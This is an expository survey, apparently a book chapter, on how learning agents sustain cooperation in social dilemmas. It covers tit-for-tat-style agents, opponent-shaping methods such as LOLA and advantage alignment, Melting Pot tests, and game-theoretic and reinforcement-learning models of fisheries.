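In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) built an agent from these parts called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). They wanted it to keep four properties of tit-for-tat: being simple for a partner to understand, nice (it begins by cooperating), provokable (it resists exploitation) and forgiving (it tries to return to cooperation).

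### Tit-for-tat from learned parts

The agent can practise in the game for as long as it likes, but then meets an unknown partner and plays only once. It can't threaten to defect in the next game, so it has to retaliate within this one. The construction goes as follows:

1. Train two agents side by side, each on its own reward. In the games tested, this produced defectors.
2. Train two more agents, each on the sum of both rewards. This is equivalent to a single controller moving both players, so the usual convergence guarantees for one learner apply again.
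3. In the real game, start with the cooperative policy. After each step, compare the partner's action a′ with the action a* that the cooperative policy would have chosen for it, and estimate the partner's gain, D = Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a*). Here Q is the partner's expected return if it takes that action now and both players cooperate afterwards.
4. Keep a running total of these gains, and go on cooperating while the total stays below a threshold.
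5. When the total crosses the threshold, play the selfish policy for k steps, with k long enough that the partner loses more than a fixed multiple of what it gained. Then reset the total and cooperate again.

To estimate D, the agent simulates many copies of the game from the current state. The partner starts with a′ in half of them and with a* in the other half, and both players then follow the cooperative policies. The estimate is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves.

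Suppose each player earns 0.1 points per step when both cooperate and nothing when both defect, and the partner takes a coin worth 1 point that it should have left alone. Without discounting, ten steps of mutual defection cancel the partner's gain. If the rule requires the partner to lose twice what it gained, the agent has to retaliate for just over twenty steps.

The agent measures what the partner gained and ignores the particular actions it took. A partner that walks to its own coin by an unexpected route has gained nothing, so D averages zero and cooperation continues. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a version of grim trigger that defects forever after any unexpected action. It performed almost exactly like an agent that always defects, because every partner eventually takes an unexpected action.

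### What the proof requires

Under certain conditions, even a partner that knows everything about the game and about amTFT does best by cooperating whenever amTFT cooperates. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove this on four assumptions:

- From every state, permanent mutual cooperation is worth more to the partner than permanent mutual defection, by a margin greater than d*/γ. Here d* is the most that the partner can gain from one deviation, and dividing by γ accounts for retaliation starting one step later.
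- While amTFT retaliates, the partner can do no better than to defect too.
- Any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other, and all of them divide the rewards in the same way. Otherwise the players would also have to agree on how to cooperate.
- The agent has the exact policies and values, and there is no noise.

Because of its margin, the first assumption holds only when agents are patient enough, as in the folk theorem. In the coin example, permanent cooperation is worth 0.1/(1 − γ) more than permanent defection and d* is 1, so the assumption holds when γ is above about 0.91.

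Trained networks never satisfy the last assumption exactly, so the theorem motivates the design but does not guarantee how the trained agent will behave. The threshold in step 4 allows for some of this error, but it also lets a partner make small gains from defecting without being punished. A partner that always defects can keep exploiting amTFT a little, because each return to cooperation gives it another chance to gain by defecting.

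### How well it worked

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in two games. One was Coins, the Coin Game described earlier, on a five-by-five grid. The other was the Atari game Pong, with the rewards changed so that a player gained 1 for scoring a point and lost 2 for conceding one. The best joint plan was therefore to keep the rally going forever. Agents learned Pong from the screen image. Selfishly trained pairs grabbed every coin and played Pong to win, while cooperatively trained pairs took only their own coins and hit the ball gently back and forth.

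In Coins, the average total rewards to the player named in each row were:

| Policy | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| always defect | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Defecting raises a player's reward from 68 to 109 against an unconditional cooperator, but lowers it from 65 to 32 against amTFT. Two amTFT agents do nearly as well as two unconditional cooperators, and an amTFT agent loses far less to a defector than an unconditional cooperator does.

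In Pong, two amTFT players averaged −2, close to the −1 of two cooperators and better than the −7 of two defectors. But the paper's tables are inconsistent on whether amTFT gives its partner a reason to cooperate. In the summary table, the partner scores 2.5 points more by cooperating than by defecting, while in the full tournament results it scores −4 either way.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze an amTFT agent in Coins and trained a new selfish learner against it. The learner came to cooperate, whereas selfish learners paired with a frozen cooperator learned to exploit it. A learner without a built-in tit-for-tat strategy can therefore learn from its rewards alone that defecting earns less than cooperating, provided its partner already reciprocates. They tried to repeat the test in Pong but failed because training was unstable at the high discount factor it needed.

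### What it takes for granted

An amTFT agent has access to much more information than an independent learner. Its training uses both players' rewards, and during play it observes the full state and everything its partner does. It also needs a working copy of the environment to simulate the game from the current state. The agent has no explicit description of the environment dynamics, but it can run them at any time, which is almost as good for this purpose.

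In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich replaced the simulations with a network that estimates the partner's gains directly, but it maintained cooperation less efficiently. Small biases in its estimates add up over hundreds of steps. Cooperative players also never visit the states in which somebody cheats, so the researchers had to mix selfish and random behaviour into the training to cover those states.

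amTFT needs a simulator, which a fisher on a shared lake does not have. It also cannot distinguish overfishing from a bad breeding year without seeing the neighbour's catch. Finally, it defines cooperation as maximising the sum of the rewards, which is reasonable when the players are in the same position, but a large fleet and a small one could disagree about that definition.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

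Reciprocity in amTFT is designed by hand. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked whether it could emerge from agents that maximise only their own returns but expect their partners to learn. Their method, LOLA, modifies the policy gradient.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive learner treats θ₂ as fixed and moves its own parameters in the direction that raises V₁ fastest:

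θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here δ is the step size, and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise its return after the partner's next learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The partner's step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how the agent plays. Differentiating through that step adds a second term to the update:

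θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would redirect the partner's learning, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would benefit from a change in the partner's policy.

For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player's average payoff is 1, plus 3 times the other's rate of cooperation, minus its own rate. If the partner cooperates at random in a fraction x of rounds, and the agent copies the partner's last move with probability r and otherwise defects, the agent averages 1 + 3x − rx and the partner averages 1 + 3rx − x.

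Raising r lowers a naive agent's payoff at the rate x, so the agent reduces r until it always defects. But the partner's payoff changes with x at the rate 3r − 1, so a higher r pushes the partner towards cooperation, which raises the agent's payoff at the rate 3 − r. LOLA's extra term is therefore 3(3 − r)η. When x and r are both 0.5, this term is 7.5η and the direct loss is 0.5, so the LOLA agent raises r if η is greater than 1/15. As long as r is above one third, a partner that follows its own gradient cooperates more and more.

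The three versions of LOLA need different information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used to test them, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2.

| Learner | What it needs to know about the partner | Average per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Own-colour coins in the Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive, from samples | nothing | −1.98 | about half |
| LOLA, exact | parameters and payoffs, with a formula for the returns | −1.06 | not possible |
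| LOLA, from samples | parameters and rewards | −1.17 | about 80% |
| LOLA with a model of the partner | actions and rewards | not reported | about 60% |

With exact gradients, LOLA agents played consistently with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time. A version that works from samples needs no formula, but the agent must still read its partner's parameters, which real fishers and firms cannot do. The last version estimates those parameters from the partner's behaviour, and much of the cooperation disappears. Foerster and colleagues explain that many different neural network parameters produce the same behaviour, so the agent cannot recover the true ones, and its estimates add noise to the update.

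### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA agents behave differently with different partners. When a LOLA agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the naive learner averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

Game theorists call this extortion. A player makes it worthwhile for its partner to cooperate but keeps most of the benefit. In the example above, r = 0.4 is enough for a naive partner to learn to cooperate in every round. The agent then gets 3.6 per round and the partner 1.2, the same deal as between Bob and Ann in the previous section.

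Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that extortion also leads to cooperation when two extorters meet, because each faces a partner that rewards cooperation and so learns to cooperate more. On this account, LOLA succeeds because it looks only a step or so ahead, so its simulated partner still resembles the LOLA agent it is actually playing. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA look many steps ahead, the simulated partner became a naive learner. The two agents then tried to extort each other, and both earned little.

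Their own method does not need the partner's parameters. One long episode contains many ordinary games. A naive partner updates its policy between games, and the agent remembers all of them. The agent's actions in an early game affect its later rewards by changing what the partner learns, so a policy gradient can capture this effect. The partner learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so the method credits each action with later rewards averaged over the whole batch. An older method, model-free opponent shaping, does not average rewards this way, and agents trained with it on the same network ended up defecting.

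The agents trained by Meulemans and colleagues extorted naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated with one another, but only if their training group had included naive learners. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against one another. In a two-player version of Clean Up, where players can freeze each other with a beam, agents trained the same way in a mixed group froze each other less, shared the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with rival methods.

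### Aligning advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce the same idea to a formula that fits into ordinary policy-gradient training. The advantage A of a step is how much better it leaves a player than that player would expect on average from the same state. Policy gradients make an action more likely when its advantage is positive. Duque and colleagues replace the agent's advantage at step t with:

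A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) ] · A₂(t)

The sum over earlier steps k measures how well the agent has done so far. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, and β reflects how strongly the partner favours actions with higher value. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for the partner, and βγ is 0.45. If the sum is 2, A* is −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, and the agent learns to help. If the sum is −2, A* is −1.4, and it learns to refuse. This is tit-for-tat, except that the agent responds to how well it has done lately instead of to the partner's last move. Agents trained this way in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma play something close to tit-for-tat.

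The formula needs no simulated learning steps and handles continuous actions. In a bargaining game where two players bid any amount from 0 to 5 for items that they value differently, ordinary learners bid high for everything and did badly against each other. Learners trained on the sum of the rewards did well together, but selfish learners exploited them. Duque and colleagues' agents cooperated with each other and were not exploited by constant high bidders. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives a version for more than two players that adds up the other players' advantages.

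The method still needs A₂, which it learns from the partner's rewards. Access to those rewards would have given the agents an unfair edge in the bargaining game, so Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public.

### Working out the partner during play

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents without most of this information. The agents played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could remember the whole game. Half of an agent's games were against another learner. The other half were against simple players whose chance of cooperating after each possible pair of moves in the previous round was drawn at random. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they faced.

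To do well, the agents had to identify the partner from its moves and adapt within the game, while their networks stayed fixed. This adaptation made them open to extortion, as naive learners are, and mutual extortion again led them to cooperate. This happened with each of two training algorithms. When the researchers revealed the partner's identity at the start, or removed the simple players from training, the agents defected.

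Agents cooperate less when they know more about their partner. This is odd, but it fits the explanation, because an agent that knows its partner from the start has no need to adapt during the game, so the partner has no adaptation to shape. The result is not entirely secure, since in a separate test of the mechanism some pairs trained with the simpler algorithm began to cooperate and then fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues also tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each move is already labelled as cooperation or defection.

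Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, let a network discover the learning rule itself. Once trained, the rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and experience, including the partner's observed moves. It had the best average score in tournaments covering four matrix games and the Coin Game, although some of its rivals had access to their opponents' policies or parameters. It also did best when playing against itself, but some of the cooperation between copies was built in, because Lee and colleagues credited both players with the average of their returns when training the rule against its own copy.

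*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method for influencing what a partner believes instead of how its parameters change. The method helped in small, controlled games, but in richer games with hidden roles the results depended heavily on how well the agent estimated values.

### Unfamiliar partners

All these agents learned with particular kinds of partner, and the pricing algorithms in the previous section showed how badly cooperation can fail when the partners change. Melting Pot tests how agents perform with unfamiliar partners. Each test combines a substrate, meaning the map and its rules, with a background population of ready-made agents. Researchers can train their own agents, the focal population, on the substrate, but these agents meet the background population only in the test. The score is the focal agents' average return.

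Duque and colleagues tested their aligned agents in Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which seven players eat apples that stop growing back once a patch is bare. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfish baseline trained for a billion steps scores 1, the aligned agents scored 1.63, the next best method 0.94, and agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards 0.39. This is good evidence that reciprocity can survive a minority of exploiters. However, the researchers followed the practice of picking the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse, and they tested only this one Melting Pot game.

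A contest built on Melting Pot gave broader and less encouraging results. The organisers tested agents from 23 teams in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The winner used a hard-coded policy written for the particular substrates. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated each entry's cooperative abilities by comparing its scores with the kinds of cooperation that each scenario called for. The top entries tended to do well where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-scoring entries seemed to cooperate better.

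These estimates depend on human judgements about what each scenario demands, which Tešić and colleagues want to refine. But under the scoring rule, an agent that harvests efficiently can earn a high return without cooperating at all, so a high score against strangers doesn't show that the agent kept cooperating with them. The amTFT results table for Coins is more informative here because it shows what each kind of partner would gain by switching.

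### Who supplied the strategy?

amTFT takes its strategy from game theory, along with the conditions under which that strategy works. The agent starts by cooperating, makes cheating unprofitable, and then forgives. It learns what would be too hard to specify by hand, such as how to keep a rally going from screen images and how much a partner gains from a single uncooperative action.

Learning contributed more in the later work. Nobody programmed LOLA agents to play tit-for-tat, and the agents of Weis and colleagues received no model of how their partners learn. Even so, researchers needed the theory of extortion to explain why these agents cooperate and to see that the training group had to be mixed. The two-player Clean Up is the closest example of agents learning both whom to reward and how in an environment where moves are not labelled as cooperation or defection. There too, the researchers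 had to prepare the naive partners separately, because those partners would have learned too slowly from scratch.

Combining the two also creates a problem that neither has alone. If amTFT's cooperative policy maximised the sum of the players' rewards, a partner could gain by deviating from it only at the agent's expense. But a learned policy is never perfect, so a partner that is better at collecting its own coins will earn more than the policy predicts, and amTFT will treat the difference as defection and retaliate.

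## Continuous stocks and harvests: the case of fisheries

The lake in the earlier examples was either healthy or poor, and a fisher harvested it either hard or lightly. Real stocks and catches can take any value. Overfishing is therefore a matter of degree, because a fleet can take a little too much every year without any single catch that looks like defection. Fisheries are useful for comparing game theory with learning agents because economists have solved some fishing games exactly, and researchers have trained deep learners on others with no known exact solution.

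### The fish war

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two countries that fish the same waters. Let x be the stock at the start of the year, in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1, and let c₁ and c₂ be the two catches. The remaining fish then grow to

x′ = (x − c₁ − c₂)^α

Here α is a growth parameter between 0 and 1, not a learning rate. Each country's reward is the logarithm of its catch, so doubling the catch adds the same reward whatever its size. Both countries know the growth rule, see the stock every year, and choose their catch based only on the current stock.

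To find the equilibrium, suppose that country 2 always takes a share λ of the stock, and work out country 1's best response:

1. Guess that a stock of x is worth V(x) = A log x + B to country 1.
2. If country 1 takes a share s, a fraction 1 − λ − s of the stock remains. The Bellman equation is then V(x) = max [ log(sx) + αγA log((1 − λ − s)x) + γB ], where the maximum is over s.
3. Compare the multiples of log x on the two sides. They match if A = 1 + αγA, so A = 1/(1 − αγ), and the guess was right.
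4. Set the derivative with respect to s to zero. This gives 1/s = αγA/(1 − λ − s), so s = (1 − αγ)(1 − λ).
5. In a symmetric equilibrium both countries take the same share, so s = λ and each takes (1 − αγ)/(2 − αγ).

A sole owner has no rival, so λ is 0 in step 4 and the owner takes 1 − αγ. Two countries that maximise their joint reward take the same total and split it.

With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, each rival takes about 35 per cent of the stock, and together they leave 29 per cent. Joint management takes 55 per cent and leaves 45 per cent. If a fraction ρ remains each year, the stock settles at ρ^(α/(1−α)), which equals ρ when α = 0.5. The steady stock is therefore about 0.29 under rivalry and 0.45 under joint management. Each country catches 0.103 a year as a rival and would catch 0.124 under joint management, or 20 per cent more. *Fish Wars* extends the model to any number of countries and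 to coalitions among them. The outcome gets worse as the number of countries grows, and with ten separate countries the same calculation gives a steady stock of less than 0.08.

### Why rivals overfish

If a country leaves a fish in the sea, its rival will take a share λ of what it grows into. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) shows that the conditions for the best catch with and without a rival differ only by a factor of 1 − λ. In the example, each country values next year's fish at only 65 per cent of what they would be worth to a sole owner.

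Amir and Nannerup then change the model so that both countries must commit at the start to a complete schedule of catches, which neither can revise as the stock changes. Since the rival's catches are now fixed amounts, a country that leaves extra fish in the sea gets all the benefit from them. The equilibrium is then the same as the joint optimum. Amir and Nannerup therefore suggest that regulators could ask fishers to submit binding plans. They limit the proposal to cases where growth is predictable and one fisher's catch doesn't affect another's price.

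Remembering past catches can also help the countries cooperate. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) lets them threaten to return to the rivals' equilibrium forever if anyone overfishes. With α = 0.5, this threat is enough to sustain the joint optimum when γ is above about 0.55. The stock in the same fishery can therefore settle at 0.29 or 0.45, depending on whether strategies may use the current stock, a fixed schedule or the whole history. To predict the outcome in a real fishery, a theorist must first decide which of these kinds of strategy its users can follow.

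### When the formula fails

The fish war has a simple solution because the logarithm of a power is a multiple of the logarithm. The value of the stock keeps the same form from year to year, and each country catches a fixed share of the stock, whatever its size. The model also assumes that fishing costs nothing, that prices don't respond to catches, and that there is a single stock everybody can see.

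The growth rule also makes collapse impossible, because a nearly empty sea recovers very quickly. With α = 0.5, an unfished stock of 0.0001 grows a hundredfold in one year. Amir and Nannerup therefore also consider a stock that multiplies by a constant a each year. With γ = 0.9 and a = 1.15, joint management leaves 90 per cent of the fish, and the stock grows by 3.5 per cent a year. Rivals leave 82 per cent, and the stock shrinks towards zero by 6 per cent a year. Some recent simulations include a sharper collapse. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), for example, puts groups of 4 to 20 AI agents in a fishery that starts with 3,000 fish and closes permanently if fewer than 100 remain after a harvest.

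Relaxing the other assumptions usually means giving up the formula:

- **Costs and prices.** *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) adds both to a two-fisher game and finds an equilibrium numerically, but only a local one. Both fishers wait for the stock to build up at first, even after fishing has become profitable.
- **Space.** Mazari and Ruiz-Balet (2022), in *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems*, let fish spread through an area where some places are richer than others. They prove that equilibria exist in several cases, which is much less than a formula for how much to catch.
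- **Large numbers.** *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) treats each fisher as one of infinitely many, whose own catch has no effect on the stock. This simplifies the analysis but excludes small groups, where each fisher can see the damage it does.
- **Time.** If the countries choose their catches continuously instead of once a year, the fish war no longer has an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the stock, as Amir and Nannerup point out.

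A learning rule can sometimes find an equilibrium without the formula. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) applies an algorithm that varies each country's catch slightly and adjusts it according to the effect on that country's costs. In a simulated variant of the fish war, the algorithm came close to the Nash equilibrium, where the countries catch 0.3 and 0.9. With different parameter settings, it approached an outcome in which one country leads and the other adapts, with catches of 1.19 and 0.02. The programmer's settings determined the outcome, as they did for the Q-learners that set prices.

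### Rules for a single manager

Fisheries agencies usually plan as if one manager controlled the whole catch, which removes the game between fishers. The standard model is logistic growth, in which a stock X grows by rX(1 − X/K) a year. K is the carrying capacity, the level at which an unfished stock settles, and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Growth is fastest at X = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This amount is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that the stock can replace every year. With r = 0.4 and K = 10, it is 1 unit a year from a stock of 5.

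A manager can aim for this yield with either of two simple rules. Under constant escapement, the manager catches everything above a fixed stock level, here K/2, and nothing when the stock is below it. Under constant mortality, the manager catches the same fraction of the stock every year, here r/2.

Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, describe the drawbacks of both rules. An escapement rule can close a fishery for years at a time, while constant mortality is very sensitive to errors in r. If the true r is 0.4 but the manager believes it is 0.6 and takes 30 per cent of the stock a year, the stock settles at 2.5 instead of 5 and the yield falls to 0.75. If the manager believes r is 0.8 and takes 40 per cent, the stock dies out. Managers therefore often set the rate lower, for instance at 80 per cent of the calculated optimum. Most fisheries in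 the United States use some version of constant mortality, and escapement rules are uncommon except for salmon and related fish.

### Three things called "continuous"

Outside the solvable cases, researchers have to compute or learn a policy. The word "continuous" then covers three separate difficulties.

An exact table of values is impossible when the state is continuous, such as a stock measured in tonnes. This hardly matters with one stock, because a computer can divide the range into small steps. Rawat solved a one-species fishery well enough with 50 stock levels and 25 possible catches. But the table grows exponentially with the number of stocks. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues point out that three species with 1,000 levels each would need a billion entries.

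A continuous action, such as fishing effort, requires a method such as policy gradients, because Q-learning can't compare infinitely many options. But policy gradients aren't guaranteed to converge when several agents learn at once, as the cycling in linear-quadratic games showed.

Image input differs from these two, although people often group them together, because an image is just a long list of numbers. The grid in Gathering has finitely many arrangements, however many pixels are used to draw it. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, chose not to give their simulated fishers images. They argue that pixels add nothing to the social dilemma itself. Most of a network that learns from images is used to extract the state from the pixels, which makes the policy harder to study.

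This argument is good when the state is a stock and an action is an amount of effort. It is weaker when agents have to infer who is cooperating from one another's movements, or when the resource's location matters, as in the grid-world commons game of Perolat and colleagues.

### Sixty-four fishers who cannot see the stock

Danassis and colleagues based their simulation on economic models of commercial fisheries. At each step, every fisher chooses an effort between 0 and 1. If E is the total effort and s the stock, then:

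- The total catch is H = E · s/(2S), or the whole stock if that is smaller.
- The next stock is s′ = w · exp(r(1 − w/S)), where w = s − H is what remains after fishing.

S is the level at which an unfished stock settles. Most of the experiments use r = 1. Fishers share the catch in proportion to their effort. Fishing costs nothing and fish have a constant price, so a fisher's reward is its catch. The same effort catches twice as much when the stock is twice as large, so a group has a reason to keep the stock high even when it is in no danger of wiping out the fish.

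When all N fishers make full effort, they catch a fraction N/(2S) of the stock. Two limits follow from this:

- **The limit of immediate depletion** is S = N/2. At or below it, full effort by everyone empties the sea in one step.
- **The limit of sustainable harvesting** is S = eʳN/(2(eʳ − 1)), or about 0.79N when r = 1. A very small stock multiplies by eʳ each step, so it can recover if more than 1/eʳ of it survives the harvest. Above this limit, the stock survives even if everyone always makes full effort.

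Danassis and colleagues measure abundance as a multiple of the second limit. Fishing at full effort is safe when abundance is above 1, but depletes the stock immediately when abundance is 0.63 or below.

They also prove that a sole owner who doesn't discount the future should fish with full effort when a fish is worth at least as much caught as left in the sea, and not fish otherwise. The rule is all-or-nothing because each extra unit of effort adds the same amount to the quantity being maximised. To follow it, the owner must know the current stock and everyone's effort, and recalculate the switching point at every step.

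The theorem is of little help when a fish is worth exactly as much caught as left in the sea, because its condition then doesn't favour full effort over any other level. Yet the owner should keep the stock at this point. Over a long period, the total catch is essentially the sum of the growth in each step, and growth depends only on how many fish remain after the harvest. With r = 1, growth is greatest when the remaining stock is 43 per cent of S, so no policy can give a larger catch over a long period than leaving that amount every time. This is a constant escapement rule, and once the stock is at the right level, it requires steady, moderate effort. At an abundance of 0.5, each fisher should make about 34 per cent of full effort. The owner still has to observe the stock to bring it to that level and keep it there.

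Each learner has its own network, with two layers of 64 units, whose input is the learner's own effort and reward from the previous step. The learners don't observe the stock, the size of the group or what anyone else does. Danassis and colleagues trained these networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using a discount factor of 0.99, for up to 5,000 episodes of at most 500 steps. An episode ended early if the stock ran out.

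Fishers can still infer the previous stock from their own rewards. As long as they don't empty the sea, a fisher's reward divided by its effort is s/(2S), which gives the previous stock as a fraction of S. Real fishers also judge a stock by how much they catch for a given effort. But the simulated fishers have no way to tell who caused a decline.

### A signal that means nothing

In half of the main comparison, the fishers also saw a common signal, a number that cycled from 1 to N and had no connection with the fish. It works like a calendar that everyone can see. The table shows how many steps the stock lasted on average, out of 500, without the signal and then with it:

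| Fishers | Abundance 0.4 | Abundance 0.6 | Abundance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11, then 491 | 500, then 500 | 500, then 500 |
| 16 | 6, then 474 | 500, then 496 | 500, then 500 |
| 32 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 438 | 275, then 500 |
| 64 | 1, then 2 | 3, then 7 | 53, then 500 |

Even without a signal, independent learners in groups of up to 16 sustained the stock at abundances of 0.6 and above. Groups of 32 and 64 depleted it at every abundance tested below 1. The signal helped most when fish were scarce relative to group size, but it was not enough for the largest group when scarcity was severe.

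With the signal, fishers learned to take turns. In one group of four, two fished when the signal was 1 or 3 and the other two when it was 2 or 4. Without a signal, all four fished at every step in the same setting, with an average effort of about 40 per cent. In a pair with a three-value signal, the fishers alternated on two of the values and both rested on the third, as farmers leave a field fallow. Danassis and colleagues compare this to their on-off rule. Taking turns isn't necessarily a better way to use the fish, since the 40 per cent effort of the group without a signal is not far from the steady optimum of 34 per cent. In that setting, taking turns raised total reward by only 4 per cent, which could easily be chance.

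Turn-taking seems to help mainly by making coordination easier. If 64 fishers explore independently, many will sometimes make a large effort at once. A shared signal lets them coordinate their efforts without communicating, as traffic lights do for drivers. The number of signal values doesn't have to equal the number of fishers. For 32 fishers, signals with 16 to 48 values all helped, and the one with 48 helped most.

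The signal raised the group's total reward by 258 per cent on average across 44 combinations of group size and abundance, but four combinations account for about three quarters of that average. The median improvement is about 19 per cent. In one of the four, a group of 64 at an abundance of 1, total reward rose from 297 to 5,351, out of a possible maximum of about 8,400. The stock lasted all 500 steps with and without the signal, but without it the fishers kept the stock so low that they caught almost nothing.

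It is less clear that the signal solves the social dilemma. The experiment measured how well the groups did, not whether one fisher could gain by fishing on everybody's days. In a group of 64, a cheat would bear little of the damage, and the others would see only a slightly poorer catch. A best-response test like the one that exposed the pricing algorithms would settle this. Until someone runs it, the safest reading is that the signal helps selfish learners coordinate, and that poor coordination was a large part of their problem.

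*Kant-Q* (2026) handles coordination more directly. It uses a version of the lake from the language-model experiments described earlier, with eight possible catches, and learns a single action for all the fishers to take at each stock level. The lake survives all twelve months, and each fisher catches 120 tons, or 10 a month. This works well for computing what everyone should do, but it leaves out the temptation to take more than the others.

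### The choice of algorithm

Danassis and colleagues also tried deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another standard method for continuous actions. It trains one network to estimate the value of any level of effort and a second to choose the level with the highest estimated value. DDPG did not learn a sustainable policy in any setting, with or without the signal.

They suspect that PPO succeeded because it limits how much a policy can change in one update. In a fishery near the limit of immediate depletion, one large update towards more effort can empty the sea, and the fishers then gather little experience of anything but an empty sea. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by running PPO without the limit on updates.

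Both groups face the same rewards and the same growth rule, so game theory would make the same prediction for both. The difference between them comes entirely from how they learn. PPO isn't generally cooperative, since it was among the algorithms least prone to collusion in the pricing simulations.

### A rough answer to a better model

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues instead use deep learning to ask when an approximate solution to a good model is better than an exact solution to a crude one. Ecologists build detailed models of fish populations but test only a few simple rules on them, while economists search many more policies in very simple models.

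They compared constant escapement, constant mortality and PPO on four simulated fisheries, each with random variation from year to year:

| Model | Species | Fished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one, with a fixed number of predators | that species | PPO learns the escapement rule, and constant mortality does considerably worse |
| 2 | two competing species and a predator | one competitor | all about equal |
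| 3 | the same three | both competitors | PPO does best, then constant mortality, then escapement |
| 4 | the same three, but one competitor's growth rate halves over a century | both competitors | the same order as in model 3 |

The single manager knew the exact size of every stock and chose what fraction of each fished species to catch. The reward was the total catch over 200 years. If any species fell to 0.05 or below, a drop of at least 90 per cent from its natural level, the run ended with a penalty. The penalty was larger the earlier this happened.

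In the three-species models, the predator was usually the first to reach that point, because the fishery was taking its food. The PPO policy resembled an escapement rule whose thresholds depended on the other species. When the predator became scarce, the manager fished both competitors less, which gave the predator a chance to recover. A constant-mortality policy could also prevent most crashes, but only at lower catch rates, which noticeably reduced the total reward.

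The comparison doesn't quite match the question, because Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tuned the two simple rules on the full simulator for each model rather than deriving them from a crude one. This favours the simple rules, so PPO's advantage in models 3 and 4 is impressive. However, that advantage could come mostly from extra information, because only the PPO policy could respond to the predator. An escapement rule with thresholds that rose as the predator declined might have achieved much of the gain and been far easier to explain to a fishing fleet.

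The simulator also has to be accurate. In a robustness test, the researchers varied its parameters at random and found that PPO still outperformed escapement. But they retrained PPO for each new set of parameters, so the test doesn't show how a policy would perform in a fishery that differs from the model it was trained on.

In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) address some of these limits by simulating walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta. The model has 20 age classes and occasional years with ten to thirty times the usual number of young fish. The manager sees only a survey of total weight, with an error of about 10 per cent, and in some versions the average weight of a fish. Numerically optimised harvest rules did considerably better than the standard ones. Giving a neural network the average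 weight as well helped when only large trophy fish counted, but not when the aim was a large or steady catch.

Neither study contains a social dilemma, since one manager sets the catch for everybody. They show how learning can help with complicated ecology. Danassis and colleagues instead model many fishers competing in a simple ecology.

### What it is worth to know the growth curve

Rawat's fishery also has only one fisher, but it measures something that the other studies leave out, the cost of learning. The stock follows the logistic curve with r = 0.4 and K = 10, plus random variation. A catch of h earns a profit of 2h − 0.1h², and no catch can exceed 1.5. Each method ran for 500 periods in a single continuing fishery. Rawat added up how much less it earned than a planner who knew everything, who made a profit of roughly 935:

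| Method | What it knows or learns | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| recursive least squares | knows the form of the growth curve, the price and the costs; estimates r and K | 14 |
| model-based planner | knows the form of the equations; estimates r, K, the price and the costs | 15 |
| tabular Q-learning | estimates action values without a model | 275 |
| constant catch of 0.5 | learns nothing | 447 |
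| genetic algorithm | searches for a good constant catch | 706 |
| short-sighted fisher | maximises this period's profit | 753 |

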